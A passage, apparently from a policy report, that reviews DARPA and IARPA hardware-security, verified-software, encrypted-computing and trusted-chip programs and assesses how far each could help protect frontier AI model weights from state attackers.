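The processor encrypts all pointers, so an attacker who reads one sees only an encrypted value. It also randomizes the layout of memory and how it represents pointers. At regular intervals, in a step the Michigan team calls "churn," the processor picks new keys and a new random arrangement and re-encrypts everything that depended on the old ones. An attacker who has worked out an address must use it before the next churn or start again.

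Whether an attack on Morpheus succeeds therefore depends on the attacker's luck and time, whereas CHERI's bounds check gives the same result on every attempt. Morpheus also doesn't help against a program that already has permission to read the weights, because that program doesn't need to find a hidden address.

### Sanctum and HARD

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built Sanctum, a processor with enclaves, which are sealed areas where a program can run even if an attacker controls the operating system. A small security monitor manages the enclaves. Cache response times can often leak information between programs that share a processor, so Sanctum divides the cache between programs and clears other shared parts of the processor when it switches between them. Of the SSITH designs in the public test, Sanctum is the closest to the confidential computing that AI companies want.

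Lockheed Martin left the main processor almost unchanged. Its design, Hardware Architecture Resilience by Design (HARD), adds circuits that monitor instructions, compare them with expected patterns and raise an alarm at signs of an attack. A chip designer can include more or fewer of these circuits, and DARPA says they could work alongside any type of processor. How much they catch depends on how well the designers described normal behavior, so HARD offers weaker guarantees than CHERI but is easier to adopt.

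*SSITH Technology* describes all four designs but gives no figures for their effect on speed, power or chip area. An FPGA can show how many extra steps a protected processor takes, but it does not reliably show how much power and area a finished chip would need. After the public test, Keith Rebello, who had succeeded Salmon, said in The Daily Swig's *DARPA bug bounty helped strengthen research agency's security defenses* that DARPA planned to manufacture an SSITH processor to measure its performance in silicon.

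### The 2020 bug bounty

From July to October 2020, DARPA paid outside hackers to look for flaws in the four designs. The contest, called Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT), was run with the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service and the security company Synack. DARPA (2020) said beforehand that participants would reach emulated RISC-V processors through Amazon's cloud. The processors ran deliberately vulnerable software, including a voter registration system and a medical records database, and the new hardware was supposed to make the vulnerabilities harmless.

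More than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on the contest and tested more than 980 running copies of a handful of processor designs. According to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021), they found ten valid vulnerabilities, of which seven were critical and three were high on the standard severity scale.

DARPA did not report how many of the ten vulnerabilities were in each design. According to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA funded project demonstrates security of puzzle protected computer processor*, the Michigan researchers Todd Austin and Lauren Biernacki, who developed Morpheus, wrote that 525 people had tried to hack it and none had succeeded. If their account is right, all ten vulnerabilities were in the other three designs.

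Only a minority of the reports involved the weaknesses that DARPA had planted, which is good evidence that the designs handled familiar kinds of attack. Most came from a harder challenge, in which participants could write any vulnerable program they liked and try to exploit it despite the hardware's security claims. This challenge gave participants more freedom than an intruder would have on a well-run AI server, which would run only approved programs.

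Most of the critical vulnerabilities arose where the new hardware, its firmware and the operating system interacted. Salmon had identified these boundaries as important in his plan, and wanted a "contract" between the layers, in which the hardware guarantees certain behavior, the firmware relies on that guarantee and makes its own, and the operating system relies on the firmware. If two layers are built on different interpretations of a guarantee, each can pass its own tests while the combination fails. DARPA concluded that teams should design and verify hardware and software together. The composition attack on AI servers is a similar problem, and also calls for proofs that cover the whole system.

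The teams repaired some of the flaws during the contest, and the participants confirmed that the repairs worked. DARPA reported four such repairs in its announcement but three in a separate summary. It expected the teams to fix the remaining flaws in the program's last phase or outside the funded work.

### Why ten flaws is weak evidence against a state

The participants put in little effort by the standards of an intelligence service. Each spent an average of about 22 hours, or less than three working days, on unfamiliar processors. The 1,000-person operation in the draft SL5 standard would match their total of 13,000 hours in less than two working days.

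Participants in the contest also found one valid vulnerability for every 1,300 hours of work, about eight months of one person's time. A state could easily put in that much work, and it might need only one vulnerability.

Bug bounties also count only the flaws that people choose to report. FETT participants competed for cash rewards, which gave them an incentive to report what they found. An intelligence service would keep its discoveries secret and combine them, perhaps with a stolen password or an employee's help. DARPA did not report how many vulnerabilities the same people would have found in the same time on ordinary processors, so we can't tell from the contest how much harder the new hardware made their work.

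FETT was still a more serious test than most research prototypes get. Outsiders trying to break the designs found critical flaws that the designers had missed, and the testing probably cost a small part of the program's budget. A program for AI hardware would need the same kind of test, but with physical access to the machines, testers who know how state attackers work, and far more time.

### Evaluation tools

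SSITH spent substantial money on measuring hardware security as well as building it. Salmon had observed that researchers generally lacked numerical measures of hardware security, which made it hard to decide whether a defense justified 5 percent more chip area. The software company Galois won a contract worth up to $4.5 million in its first phase to develop measurement methods and tools, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA extends contract with Galois for trusted computing hardware design tools* reported a further $9.9 million. The two sums together exceed the original award to any of the six design teams listed above.

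Galois also built the platform that let hundreds of people attack emulated processors at once. In June 2021, DARPA (2021) released the platform and its tools as open source, so other researchers can test new designs with them. DARPA had also planned to publish some of the RISC-V designs. The platform may be the program's most reusable result, because no chip maker has to adopt it. Emulating a whole AI accelerator would be much harder, but researchers could use a similar platform to test the small processors that control one.

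### From prototype to product

By early 2021, the SSITH designs had worked on emulated processors while outsiders attacked them, which would put the designs at about TRL 4 or 5. For the last phase, DARPA wanted the teams to manufacture a chip and apply their methods to Arm and x86, the two instruction sets that most phones, personal computers and servers use.

DARPA chose Lockheed Martin's design, HARD, for the chip. The company received a $13.6 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to develop ASIC hardware to counter cyber vulnerabilities* (2021). DARPA (2021) said that October that the plan was to spend two years putting HARD into a custom chip with a two-core Arm processor. HARD leaves the main processor unchanged, which is an advantage for a contractor who has to work with another company's processor, though DARPA did not give this as a reason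 for its choice.

DARPA has since marked the program complete. It says on its web page that SSITH technologies have been incorporated into commercial designs, but it doesn't name any company or product, so outsiders can't check the claim or judge how much of the protection the commercial versions kept.

CHERI has the clearest path to industry, though much of that work happened outside SSITH. Arm built a prototype CHERI processor called Morello with support from Britain's Digital Security by Design program and began distributing it to researchers in 2022. In 2023, the processor designer Codasip announced a RISC-V core with CHERI for chip makers to license. Draper spun off a company called Dover Microsystems in 2017 to sell tag-checking hardware, but that technology came from an earlier DARPA program, so the company is not evidence that SSITH's own results reached the market.

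Salmon foresaw that adoption would be difficult. He told bidders that they had to convince companies that security was in their interest, and he complained that chip makers offered only the security features they could charge for. DARPA was already seeking the participation of Intel, Xilinx, Texas Instruments, NXP and the medical device maker Medtronic. Yet Military & Aerospace Electronics listed nine original contractors: five universities, two research organizations, a defense company and Galois. None was a commercial chip maker, so other companies would decide whether to sell the protection the contractors developed.

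### What carries over to AI clusters

SSITH is most useful for the ordinary processors around an AI accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still rely on the host computer for part of their protection, and CHERI or something similar would make the host harder to take over through a software bug. Accelerators also contain small control processors, and NVIDIA already uses RISC-V for some of its own. These control processors are much closer in size to the processors that the SSITH teams modified, and their firmware is often written in C, where buffer errors are common.

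SSITH's results may not apply to the part of an accelerator that does the calculations. The largest SSITH processor had about 25 million transistors, compared with about 208 billion in a Blackwell accelerator. An accelerator also runs thousands of calculations in parallel and moves data much faster than a conventional processor, so the slowdown from checking each access may not be the same. Any slowdown would also matter more, because a 10 percent slowdown in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators is equivalent to losing 10,000 of them. But weights sit in large uniform blocks, and a chip might be able to check permission once for a whole block instead of once for each number. SSITH did not test this, and it would be a sensible subject for new research.

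Physical access was outside the program's scope. CHERI checks the instructions that pass through the processor, so it can't stop someone who attaches a probe to the wires between the processor and its memory. Morpheus encrypts the pointers to the data, which wouldn't help if the attacker could read the data directly. Salmon also excluded hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits added during design or manufacture. All the SSITH designs assume that the factory made the chip as specified. DARPA has addressed the risk of altered chips in separate supply-chain programs.

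SSITH addressed only some side-channel attacks. Sanctum's divided cache deals with leaks that another program on the same processor can observe, which matter wherever several customers share a machine. But Salmon explicitly excluded attacks that measure a chip's electromagnetic emissions from the program, so a processor that passed every SSITH test could still leak an encryption key through those emissions.

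The largest practical obstacle to a successor program for AI accelerators is probably access to the chip. SSITH's teams could modify a processor because RISC-V is open and DARPA supplied the designs. Accelerator designs are closed, and even a monitor like HARD, which leaves the main processor unchanged, has to go on the same chip. A successor program would need at least one chip maker as a contractor from the start. It would also have to work faster. If Lockheed Martin kept to its schedule, its chip came about six years after DARPA announced SSITH, and an AI company replaces its accelerators several times in that period.

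## What have DARPA and IARPA built for isolation, verified software and encrypted computing?

A bug does less damage on an SSITH processor, but the code that handles a model's weights may still share a machine with code exposed to the internet. DARPA and IARPA have also paid for ways to run the two on separate hardware, to prove that the software has no such bugs, and to compute on data while it stays encrypted. The research on proof has gone furthest, producing a small verified kernel that withstood professional attackers while running on a helicopter. Encrypted computing could protect the weights better than either of the other approaches, but it is still many thousands of times too slow for a frontier model.

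### GAPS: dividing a program between machines

Military organizations often protect their most sensitive computers by keeping them disconnected from everything else. People still need to move data to and from them, and DARPA (2019) said that engineers usually add the connections afterward and make them extremely complex. Its Guaranteed Architecture for Physical Security (GAPS) program let developers specify the rules for moving data as they wrote the software. Hardware would enforce those rules while the software ran.

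Northrop Grumman, the contractor that combined the program's parts, illustrated the idea with simple software that adds a secret number to a number typed by a user. An ordinary compiler turns this software into a single file of machine instructions, and both numbers end up in the same memory. In Sarathy's *Guaranteed Architecture for Physical Security (GAPS)*, the compiler instead produces two files for two processors. One processor reads the user's number and sends it over a one-way connection to the other, which adds the secret number and displays the result. An attacker who takes over the first processor cannot get the secret number, because it was never stored there and no wire carries data back from the second processor.

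Peraton Labs built a working set of tools for this, called CLOSURE. Its *CLOSURE Toolchain User Manual for C Language* (2024) describes how a developer uses them.

1. The developer labels some of the program's data and functions. A label gives the level at which an item belongs, the other levels that may receive it, and any change the data must undergo on the way, such as redaction.
2. A program called the conflict analyzer works out labels for everything else and checks whether any division of the code would satisfy all the rules. If none would, it reports the conflicts and the developer rewrites the code.
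3. The tools divide the program and replace each function call across the boundary with a message. They also write the rules for the guard, a hardware device between the machines that inspects every message.
4. Another tool verifies that the divided program does the same work as the original and obeys the labels. The compiler then produces a separate file for each machine.

A developer could put an AI server's weights at one level and its internet-facing code at another. Only one function would be allowed to cross the boundary, taking in a question and returning an answer. CLOSURE would reject any other routine that tried to send the weights out. This is close to the sealed device that RAND proposed. The levels don't need to form a hierarchy, so the scheme avoids the ranked clearances that banks found useless in the Orange Book.

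The permitted function is the weak point. Every answer the model gives depends on the weights, so this function has to convert restricted data into data that is allowed to leave. Peraton Labs expects developers to audit such functions themselves and to set the security policy before they start. The secure systems of the 1980s had the same problem with their trusted programs.

Little is publicly known about how fast GAPS hardware became. GE (2019) announced a four-and-a-half-year, $8.6 million project to build a gateway called MIND, with a planned speed of up to 100 gigabits per second. At that speed, a terabyte of weights would pass through it in 80 seconds, so an AI company would have to set a far lower limit on outgoing traffic. Such a gateway belongs at the edge of a cluster because it would be much too slow inside one. A single Blackwell accelerator can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second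 with its neighbors, about 144 times MIND's planned speed.

DARPA intended to validate the GAPS components on example military systems. It now lists the program as complete, but its page, *Guaranteed Architecture for Physical Security*, gives no measured speed or field test result.

*Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays* (Cliche, Brock and colleagues) reports measurements for a similar device. It connects two virtual machines through reconfigurable hardware and moved short messages up to seven times faster than ordinary networking software. The hardware can also discard any message that is not valid JSON, a common text format. Its checker handles 24 megabits per second, or roughly 750,000 tokens, which is enough for a sizable AI service. But the checker examines only the form of a message, so an attacker who wrote the weights out as valid JSON could remove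 a terabyte in under a week.

Researchers have since applied the same kind of division to confidential computing. *Type-Directed, Secure-by-Construction Enclave Partitioning for LLVM* (2026) presents a tool that splits a program between a sealed enclave and its untrusted host. The developer marks only the places where secrets enter, and the tool infers the rest of the policy. The tool still needs work on indirect calls, where a program chooses which function to call while it is running, and AI software makes such calls constantly.

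### VirtUE: one environment for each role

IARPA's Virtuous User Environment program, or VirtUE, dealt with employees' computers. A government employee might read email, edit internal documents and administer network equipment from the same Windows desktop. Kerry Long, who managed the program, explained in Route Fifty's *IARPA VirtUE focuses on user roles for security* (2018) that hackers care little about the email itself and hope to use the same desktop to reach something more interesting. VirtUE therefore gave each role its own isolated environment in Amazon's cloud. The web browsing environment had no access to internal documents, so a malicious web page could not reach them.

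IARPA chose four teams and, ExecutiveBiz reported, engaged the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to advise on testing. One team, Star Lab, noted an unusual requirement that the environment be defensible on a completely untrusted computing foundation. Star Lab's system, Galahad, ran its own virtualization software inside Amazon's and regularly moved each virtual machine to a different host without shutting it down. After each move, an attacker who had rented space on the target's previous physical machine would have to find the target again. Benson and Zahed (2020), in *The Galahad Project*, describe moving the virtual machines faster in response to a more aggressive attack.

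Moving a virtual machine between hosts hinders another cloud customer much more than it hinders the cloud's operator. Someone who controls all the hosts can follow the machine and read its memory wherever it goes. Frequent moves are also impractical for a model that fills the memory of hundreds of accelerators.

VirtUE is more useful for the people who work with the model. An administrator at an AI company could manage the weight servers from an environment that is never used for email or web browsing, which would block a common route from a stolen password to the weights. Companies can already build something like this from commercial products. Star Lab handed Galahad to the University of Texas at San Antonio, which offered it as open-source software, according to Route Fifty's *Researchers launch secure cloud user environment* (2019). Neither that article nor the university's presentation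 gives test results for Galahad.

### seL4 and the helicopter trial

On most servers, the software that enforces isolation is an operating system kernel with millions of lines of code, and a mistake in almost any of them can give an attacker control of the machine. A microkernel does as little as possible. It controls which program may use which memory and devices, and leaves drivers, files and networking to ordinary programs.

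seL4, the kernel whose code researchers verified in 2009, is a microkernel. Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that created it, gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The original proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and left out the assembly code and the routines that start the kernel. It ran to 200,000 lines, which people wrote by hand and a computer checked. Design, documentation, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years.

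That comes to 300 verified lines per person-year, or between one and two per working day. Specialists in the 1980s managed two to six a day, but the seL4 figure also includes designing the kernel and inventing new tools. At the same rate, verifying a 500,000-line driver for an AI accelerator would take about 1,700 person-years. Companies therefore have to keep such software outside the part of the system they need to trust, or find a way to write proofs with much less labor.

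Some later projects appear to have needed less proof for each line of code. A table reproduced in microkerneldude's *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) lists 20 lines of proof per line of code for seL4, against 10 and 7.5 for two systems written in Rust, a newer programming language. The post calls such comparisons misleading. A short proof may establish a weaker property or concern simpler code, so a company cannot estimate the cost of its own proof from the ratio alone.

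DARPA tested the value of a verified kernel, seL4, in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. The teams started with a small quadcopter and moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. They divided the mission computer's programs into components, ran them on seL4, and allowed only the connections that the design required. They didn't try to verify all of the helicopter's software, and they put older software, including a Linux system that handled the camera, in its own virtual machine.

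In 2015, DARPA gave a team of professional attackers six weeks with the helicopter's computer and let them start from inside the camera's virtual machine. They could not break out of the virtual machine or disrupt the flight software. In February 2017, during a flight from Mesa, Arizona, rogue camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely and the safety pilot did not have to touch the controls.

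This is better evidence than SSITH's bug bounty, because the attackers began with a foothold and worked on one system for weeks. It is still a much weaker test than a top-priority state operation would be. The proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as its manual describes. It does not cover secrets that leak through timing, and it originally applied only to a kernel running on a single processor core.

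An AI company could divide its software the way the helicopter's was divided. The large, fast-changing programs that serve a model would run in a virtual machine, and a small set of verified programs would hold the encryption keys and control the network connection. Because accelerators can read and write the host's memory directly, the server would also need hardware that restricts which memory each device can reach, and the verified software would have to configure that hardware correctly. The weights would also sit in the accelerators' memory, which seL4 does not control, and HACMS did not test any comparable system.

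### PROVERS, TRACTOR and proofs written by AI

Proofs take a lot of work to maintain as well as to write. When a programmer changes a verified function, its proof may no longer apply, and someone with rare skills has to repair it. An AI company that updates its serving software every week could not wait for these repairs.

DARPA's PROVERS program (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems) addresses this problem. Its teams are building tools to help ordinary software engineers find and repair the parts of a proof that a code change has broken. The tools are designed to run alongside the tests that engineers already use. DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024) lists PROVERS and HACMS among eight programs on resilient software, and gives an estimate of $6.6 billion for the Pentagon's direct annual spending on cybersecurity. PROVERS would be most useful to an AI company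 for the small programs that hold keys and check outputs, which change less often than the rest of its software.

TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) aims for a weaker guarantee over far more code. Rust prevents most of the buffer errors and similar memory mistakes that C allows, through checks by the compiler and checks while the program runs. DARPA announced TRACTOR in 2024 to automate the translation with program analysis and language models. The output is supposed to look like the work of a skilled Rust programmer. A cruder translator can reproduce C-style code in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler relaxes its rules, leaving the new program hardly safer than the old one.

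There is little public evidence yet of how well TRACTOR's tools handle large programs. If they work, firmware and drivers would be good candidates for translation, because much of that code is in C. Much of the software that runs AI models is in C++, Python and specialized accelerator languages, so it would need different tools. Rust also does not stop a memory-safe program from sending the weights to the wrong place.

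Language models have made the amount of work a proof requires much less certain. A proof checker is a small program that accepts or rejects each step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 specifications and asked commercially available models to write programs and prove that they met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for automatic verification, but on only 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean, where the author of a proof has to supply more of the steps.

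These tasks are much smaller than an operating system. In early 2026, AutoReal, a proof-writing model small enough to run on a single accelerator, proved about half of 660 theorems from seL4's own proof, compared with about 27 percent in earlier attempts. But people had already designed the kernel, chosen the theorems and arranged them in a workable order, which was a large part of the original effort. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025), a Washington think tank, has asked the government to fund collections of older code matched with specifications and proofs, which could train better models.

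Writing specifications may become the harder problem as proofs become easier to produce. The natural rule for a secret, that nothing visible outside the system may depend on it, can't work for weights because a model's answers must depend on its weights to be useful. The specification therefore has to define what may leave the system, for example only text that the model produced for logged requests, up to a fixed amount per day. Someone has to choose that limit, and if the rule is careless, the weights could get out even when the software is proven to follow it.

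### DPRIVE and HECTOR: computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the accelerators with readable weights. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the result is also encrypted.

A simplified scheme shows how this is possible. The data's owner chooses a secret odd number *p* and encrypts a bit *m* (a zero or a one) as *m* + 2*r* + *pq*, where *r* is a small random number and *q* is a large one. To decrypt, the owner divides by *p* and takes the remainder, *m* + 2*r*, which is odd if the bit was one and even if it was zero. With *p* = 1,001, the numbers 50,057 and 20,031 both encrypt a one, because they leave remainders of 7 and 11. A computer that doesn't know *p* can multiply them. The product leaves a remainder of 77, which is odd, so it decrypts to one, the correct result of 1 × 1.

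The remainders also grow with every multiplication. Once they exceed *p*, decryption gives the wrong answer. In 2009 Craig Gentry showed how to refresh an encrypted number by running the decryption procedure in encrypted form, which made calculations of any length possible. This step, called bootstrapping, takes a great deal of computation. In practical schemes, each encrypted number is also much larger than the original, often tens or hundreds of times its size.

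IARPA's HECTOR program (Homomorphic Encryption Computing Techniques with Overhead Reduction) sought programming languages and tools that would let engineers without training in cryptography combine homomorphic encryption with related methods. DARPA's Data Protection in Virtual Environments program, DPRIVE, concentrated on chips. When it began in 2021, its manager Tom Rondeau said that a calculation lasting a millisecond on a laptop would take weeks on a server using homomorphic encryption. That is more than a billion times as long. DARPA funded teams led by Duality Technologies, Galois, SRI International and Intel.

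Intel demonstrated Heracles, the chip it developed under the program, in February 2026. It performed basic encrypted operations about 1,000 to 5,500 times faster than an Intel server processor. In one demonstration, a voter checked an encrypted ballot record. The lookup took 15 milliseconds on the server processor and 14 microseconds on Heracles. These gains are well below the 100,000 times that Intel described as possible in 2021, but they are a large advance for small tasks such as database searches. Galois's work led to a separate company, Niobium, which is also developing chips for encrypted computing.

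Language models need far more arithmetic. The best published reference point is Cerium, an academic system that divides encrypted calculations among several ordinary AI accelerators. In results reported in 2025, Cerium took 134 seconds to complete one pass through Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. An accelerator does the same pass without encryption in roughly a hundredth of a second, so the encrypted pass was more than 10,000 times slower.

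We can roughly estimate the time a frontier model would take by assuming that it uses 200 billion weights for each token, that the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, and that every token needs one pass.

- One token takes 134 × (200 ÷ 8) = 3,350 seconds, or 56 minutes.
- An answer of 500 tokens takes about 1.7 million seconds, or 19 days.
- A chip that was 100 times faster would still need more than four and a half hours.

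The assumptions could be several times too high or too low, and batching many requests would reduce the computation needed for each, but the product would still be unusable. Systems like Cerium normally encrypt the user's question and leave the weights readable. Encrypting the weights as well would require more computation for each multiplication, so the estimate is optimistic in this respect.

Encrypting the weights would not remove the need for secure hardware either. Someone has to decrypt the answers, and in the usual schemes the key that decrypts an answer also decrypts the weights. The company would have to keep that key in a guarded device and stop an attacker from submitting pieces of the weights to it disguised as answers. The device would still be much smaller to protect than a hall full of accelerators, which is a good reason to continue the research but doesn't justify delaying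 the other defenses.

The readiness levels below are estimates based on the tests described above. A program for AI would have to fund the work needed to close the gap between the two columns.

| Program | Missing capability it addresses | TRL in its original use | TRL for a frontier AI cluster | Follow-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAPS | Verified software, especially the sealed device around the weights | 5 | 2–3 | CLOSURE tools; later research on dividing programs |
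| VirtUE | None directly; limits the damage from a compromised staff account | 5–6 | 5, for administrators' computers only | Galahad, at the University of Texas at San Antonio |
| HACMS and seL4 | Verified software | 7 for the helicopter; 9 for seL4 | 3–4 | PROVERS; commercial use of seL4 |
| PROVERS | Verified software, at lower cost | 4–5 | 3 | Use on existing military systems |
| TRACTOR | Safer firmware and drivers, without full proof | 3–4 | 2–3 | Depends on the program's results |
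| DPRIVE | Confidential computing across a cluster | 4–5 | 2 | Intel's Heracles; Niobium's chips |
| HECTOR | Software for the same purpose | 3–4 | 2 | No known successor for AI models |

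## Can the trusted chip programs of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies cover AI accelerators?

The verified kernels and hardened processors described so far all depend on the factory having made the chip as designed. Since 2004, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have tried to make sure of this for their own chips, first by vouching for a factory and later by collecting evidence about each part. Their programs mostly cover custom military chips made with older technology. An AI accelerator is a commercial product that combines several advanced chips in one package, and the programs could currently check only a few of the steps in making one.

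### Threats to a chip before delivery

Hundreds of people at several companies design and make a modern chip, and some of them could add a malicious circuit, or hardware Trojan. In 2016, a University of Michigan team manufactured a processor with a Trojan about the size of a single logic gate. It stored a little charge each time a nearby wire switched. An attacker's program could make that wire switch rapidly by repeating a sequence of instructions that ordinary tests are very unlikely to include. Once the Trojan was fully charged, it gave the program control of the processor.

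An attacker can also alter the existing design without adding anything. Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 how a factory could change the electrical properties of a few transistors in a random number generator modeled on Intel's. The generator would still pass its self-test, but its 128-bit keys would contain only 32 unpredictable bits, leaving about 4 billion possibilities to search. An accelerator altered this way might encrypt the weights with keys the attacker could guess.

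Counterfeits are used chips relabeled as new, or cheap copies sold as the real thing. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) cites an estimate that 15 percent of the spare and replacement chips the Pentagon buys are counterfeit. An AI company that buys new accelerators from their maker faces less risk from counterfeits than a military depot looking for a part that went out of production years ago. Stolen design files let a rival copy the chip and show an attacker where to look for weaknesses, although the theft does not harm the chip.

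It is unclear how often states tamper with chips. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that China had planted tiny chips on server boards from the American company Supermicro. Supermicro and the customers named in the report denied it, and nobody has publicly produced an affected board. The US government still treats the threat as real. According to ZDNet Korea (2026), it warned in a procurement rule proposed in February 2026 that adversaries could insert hardware backdoors during chip production, and that the risk is harder to identify once a chip is inside a finished product.

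Each protective measure can detect only some of these threats.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary electrical tests | Defects and crude counterfeits | Trojans that wait for a rare signal |
| Comparing power use and timing with a chip known to be good | Larger Trojans, and worn chips sold as new | Changes smaller than the normal variation between chips |
| Removing the chip's layers one by one and imaging them | Added, missing or moved circuits | Some changes to transistor properties, and tampering with any other chip |
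| Checking the design files | Unexplained circuits, and changes between one design stage and the next | Anything added later |
| An identity tag in the package | Counterfeits and swapped parts | Anything the genuine factory did |

### The Trusted Foundry agreement with IBM

The Pentagon first relied on people it had vetted. In 2004, it and the NSA signed a contract with IBM for access to IBM's plants in East Fishkill, New York, and Burlington, Vermont. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *DOD, NSA Enter A New World Order* puts the initial value at more than $600 million over ten years. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Marie Mak's 2015 testimony for Congress's audit office, explains that the program established trust by assessing the people and processes that made the chips. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, later accredited other suppliers on the same principle.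 There were 63 by August 2014, but only IBM offered leading-edge technology.

IBM found the business hard to sustain. Mak told Congress that a leading-edge plant cost several billion dollars to build and could cost several billion more a year to run. Commercial plants cover these costs by making huge numbers of chips for consumer electronics. The Pentagon wants small batches of unusual chips, sometimes for decades, so it has little influence over what the plants do. A Defense Logistics Agency budget document from March 2014 shows $27 million to $35 million a year for the Trusted Foundry for fiscal years 2013 to 2019, far too little to keep a plant up to date.

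In October 2014, IBM agreed to transfer its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by Abu Dhabi's government, and paid it $1.5 billion to take them. The US government moved its trusted chip contract to a new American subsidiary of GlobalFoundries with special security rules. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018) estimated that the contract provided less than 2 percent of the company's revenue, and warned that either side could leave at each annual renewal.

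The plants also fell behind. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for denser transistors. In *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs*, Merritt (2017) reported that the trusted plant was limited to 32 nm and larger, and that the Pentagon hoped to use leading-edge plants by 2019. But GlobalFoundries gave up developing its 7 nm process in 2018. The Pentagon accredited the company's 12 nm process in March 2023 and had no plan then to accredit anything more advanced. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators use a 4 nm process from the Taiwanese company TSMC.

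The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) gives another reason why no leading-edge plant had joined. Such plants must recruit worldwide to find the highly specialized engineers they need, which conflicts with rules that restrict foreigners' access to military designs. More money alone would not remove that conflict. GlobalFoundries won a third ten-year contract in 2023, worth up to $3.1 billion according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*, but it still does not make leading-edge chips.

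Even with access to newer plants, the Trusted Foundry would protect the wrong thing for an AI company. In 2023, a panel of 27 experts from government, industry and universities, led by Air Force chief scientist Victoria Coleman, reported that the program mainly stops unauthorized people from seeing a classified design (Coleman 2023, *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*). It assumes, without checking, that the plant's normal practices will keep the chip free of tampering. AI companies have the opposite priority, because a hidden circuit in a chip threatens the weights more than a leaked blueprint does.

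### Splitting a chip between two factories

IARPA looked for a way to use foreign plants without trusting them. A factory makes a chip's transistors first and then adds layers of metal wiring on top. Under IARPA's Trusted Integrated Circuits program, which SAM Daily (2011) announced to bidders, an overseas plant would make the transistors and a trusted American plant would add the metal. Typically, the overseas plant also adds the lowest three or so layers of wiring, which are the finest. Its staff see millions of transistors but not most of the connections between them, so they should not be able to tell what the chip does or where to put a Trojan. IARPA's *TIC Proposers Day* (2011) set a goal of "near absolute security assurance" with the performance of the best commercial chips.

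Split manufacturing worked on a modest scale. A paper abstract reproduced by SemiWiki reports successful measurements on test chips made this way at 130 nm, a node that was already more than ten years old. Another team used the method to make a reconfigurable chip.

The secrecy was weaker than IARPA had hoped. Design software places connected parts close together to keep wires short, so an attacker at the first plant can guess that two loose ends near each other belong together. In 2013, Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri used this and similar clues to recover 96 percent of the missing connections in a set of small test circuits. Designers can move more wires into the trusted plant's layers or place parts less predictably, but both make the chip slower or more expensive. NYU Abu Dhabi's *Design-for-Trust Techniques* says these trade-offs between cost and security are limiting adoption.

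Sengupta, Nabeel and colleagues (2022) acknowledge the attacks and propose adding a lock, which consists of extra gates among the transistors that make the circuit compute the wrong results unless they receive a secret key. The trusted plant supplies the key through its wiring, so the untrusted plant has to guess the key as well as the connections.

The Potomac Institute still recommended split manufacturing in 2018, with the government owning the wiring plant. It argued that such a plant could work with any commercial supplier, ending the dependence on one company. For an accelerator, though, the plant would need equipment precise enough to add the upper wiring to a 4 nm chip, so it would cost much more than the modest plant IARPA had in mind. Accelerators also repeat the same calculating unit thousands of times, and an attacker could probably recognize those units without seeing the upper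 wiring.

Having each plant make whole chips may be more practical. Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2019) extended split manufacturing to stacks of chips, and accelerators already combine several chips in one package. A trusted plant could make a small chip that holds the encryption keys, while TSMC made the large ones. The large chips would still handle decrypted weights, so this would protect the keys better than the weights.

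### TRUST, IRIS, SHIELD and AISS

While IARPA tried to hide the design, DARPA mostly paid for ways to check whether chips had been altered. In its TRUST in Integrated Circuits program, which began in 2007, testers planted changes in sample chips and their designs, and teams from Raytheon, Luna Innovations and Xradia looked for them. Some methods involved comparing the design files before and after each stage of work. Others involved taking a finished chip apart, photographing every layer and comparing the pictures with the design. DARPA measured how many changes the teams found, how many false alarms they raised and how long they took.

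The best public evidence on this kind of inspection comes from a later German study. In 2023, Puschner and colleagues photographed four chips with an electron microscope and compared the images with design files in which a separate team had made 40 small changes. Puschner's group found 37 of the changes and missed three, all on the 28 nm chip, the most advanced of the four. This is a good result for chips of that age, but an accelerator has much smaller features and a far larger area.

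IARPA's RAVEN program, which started in 2016, aimed to image one square centimeter of a 10 nm chip in 25 days. A Blackwell accelerator has two main chips of about eight square centimeters each, so imaging both at that rate would take around 400 days. If the method destroys the chip, imaging every accelerator would also leave none to use. An inspector therefore has to examine a sample, which may not represent the rest.

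Suppose an attacker has replaced 100 accelerators in a shipment of 100,000. If an inspector picks *n* accelerators from the shipment at random, the chance of finding at least one replacement is about 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

- With 100 accelerators, the chance is about 10 percent.
- A 95 percent chance requires about 3,000. At $30,000 each, the inspector would destroy $90 million worth of accelerators.

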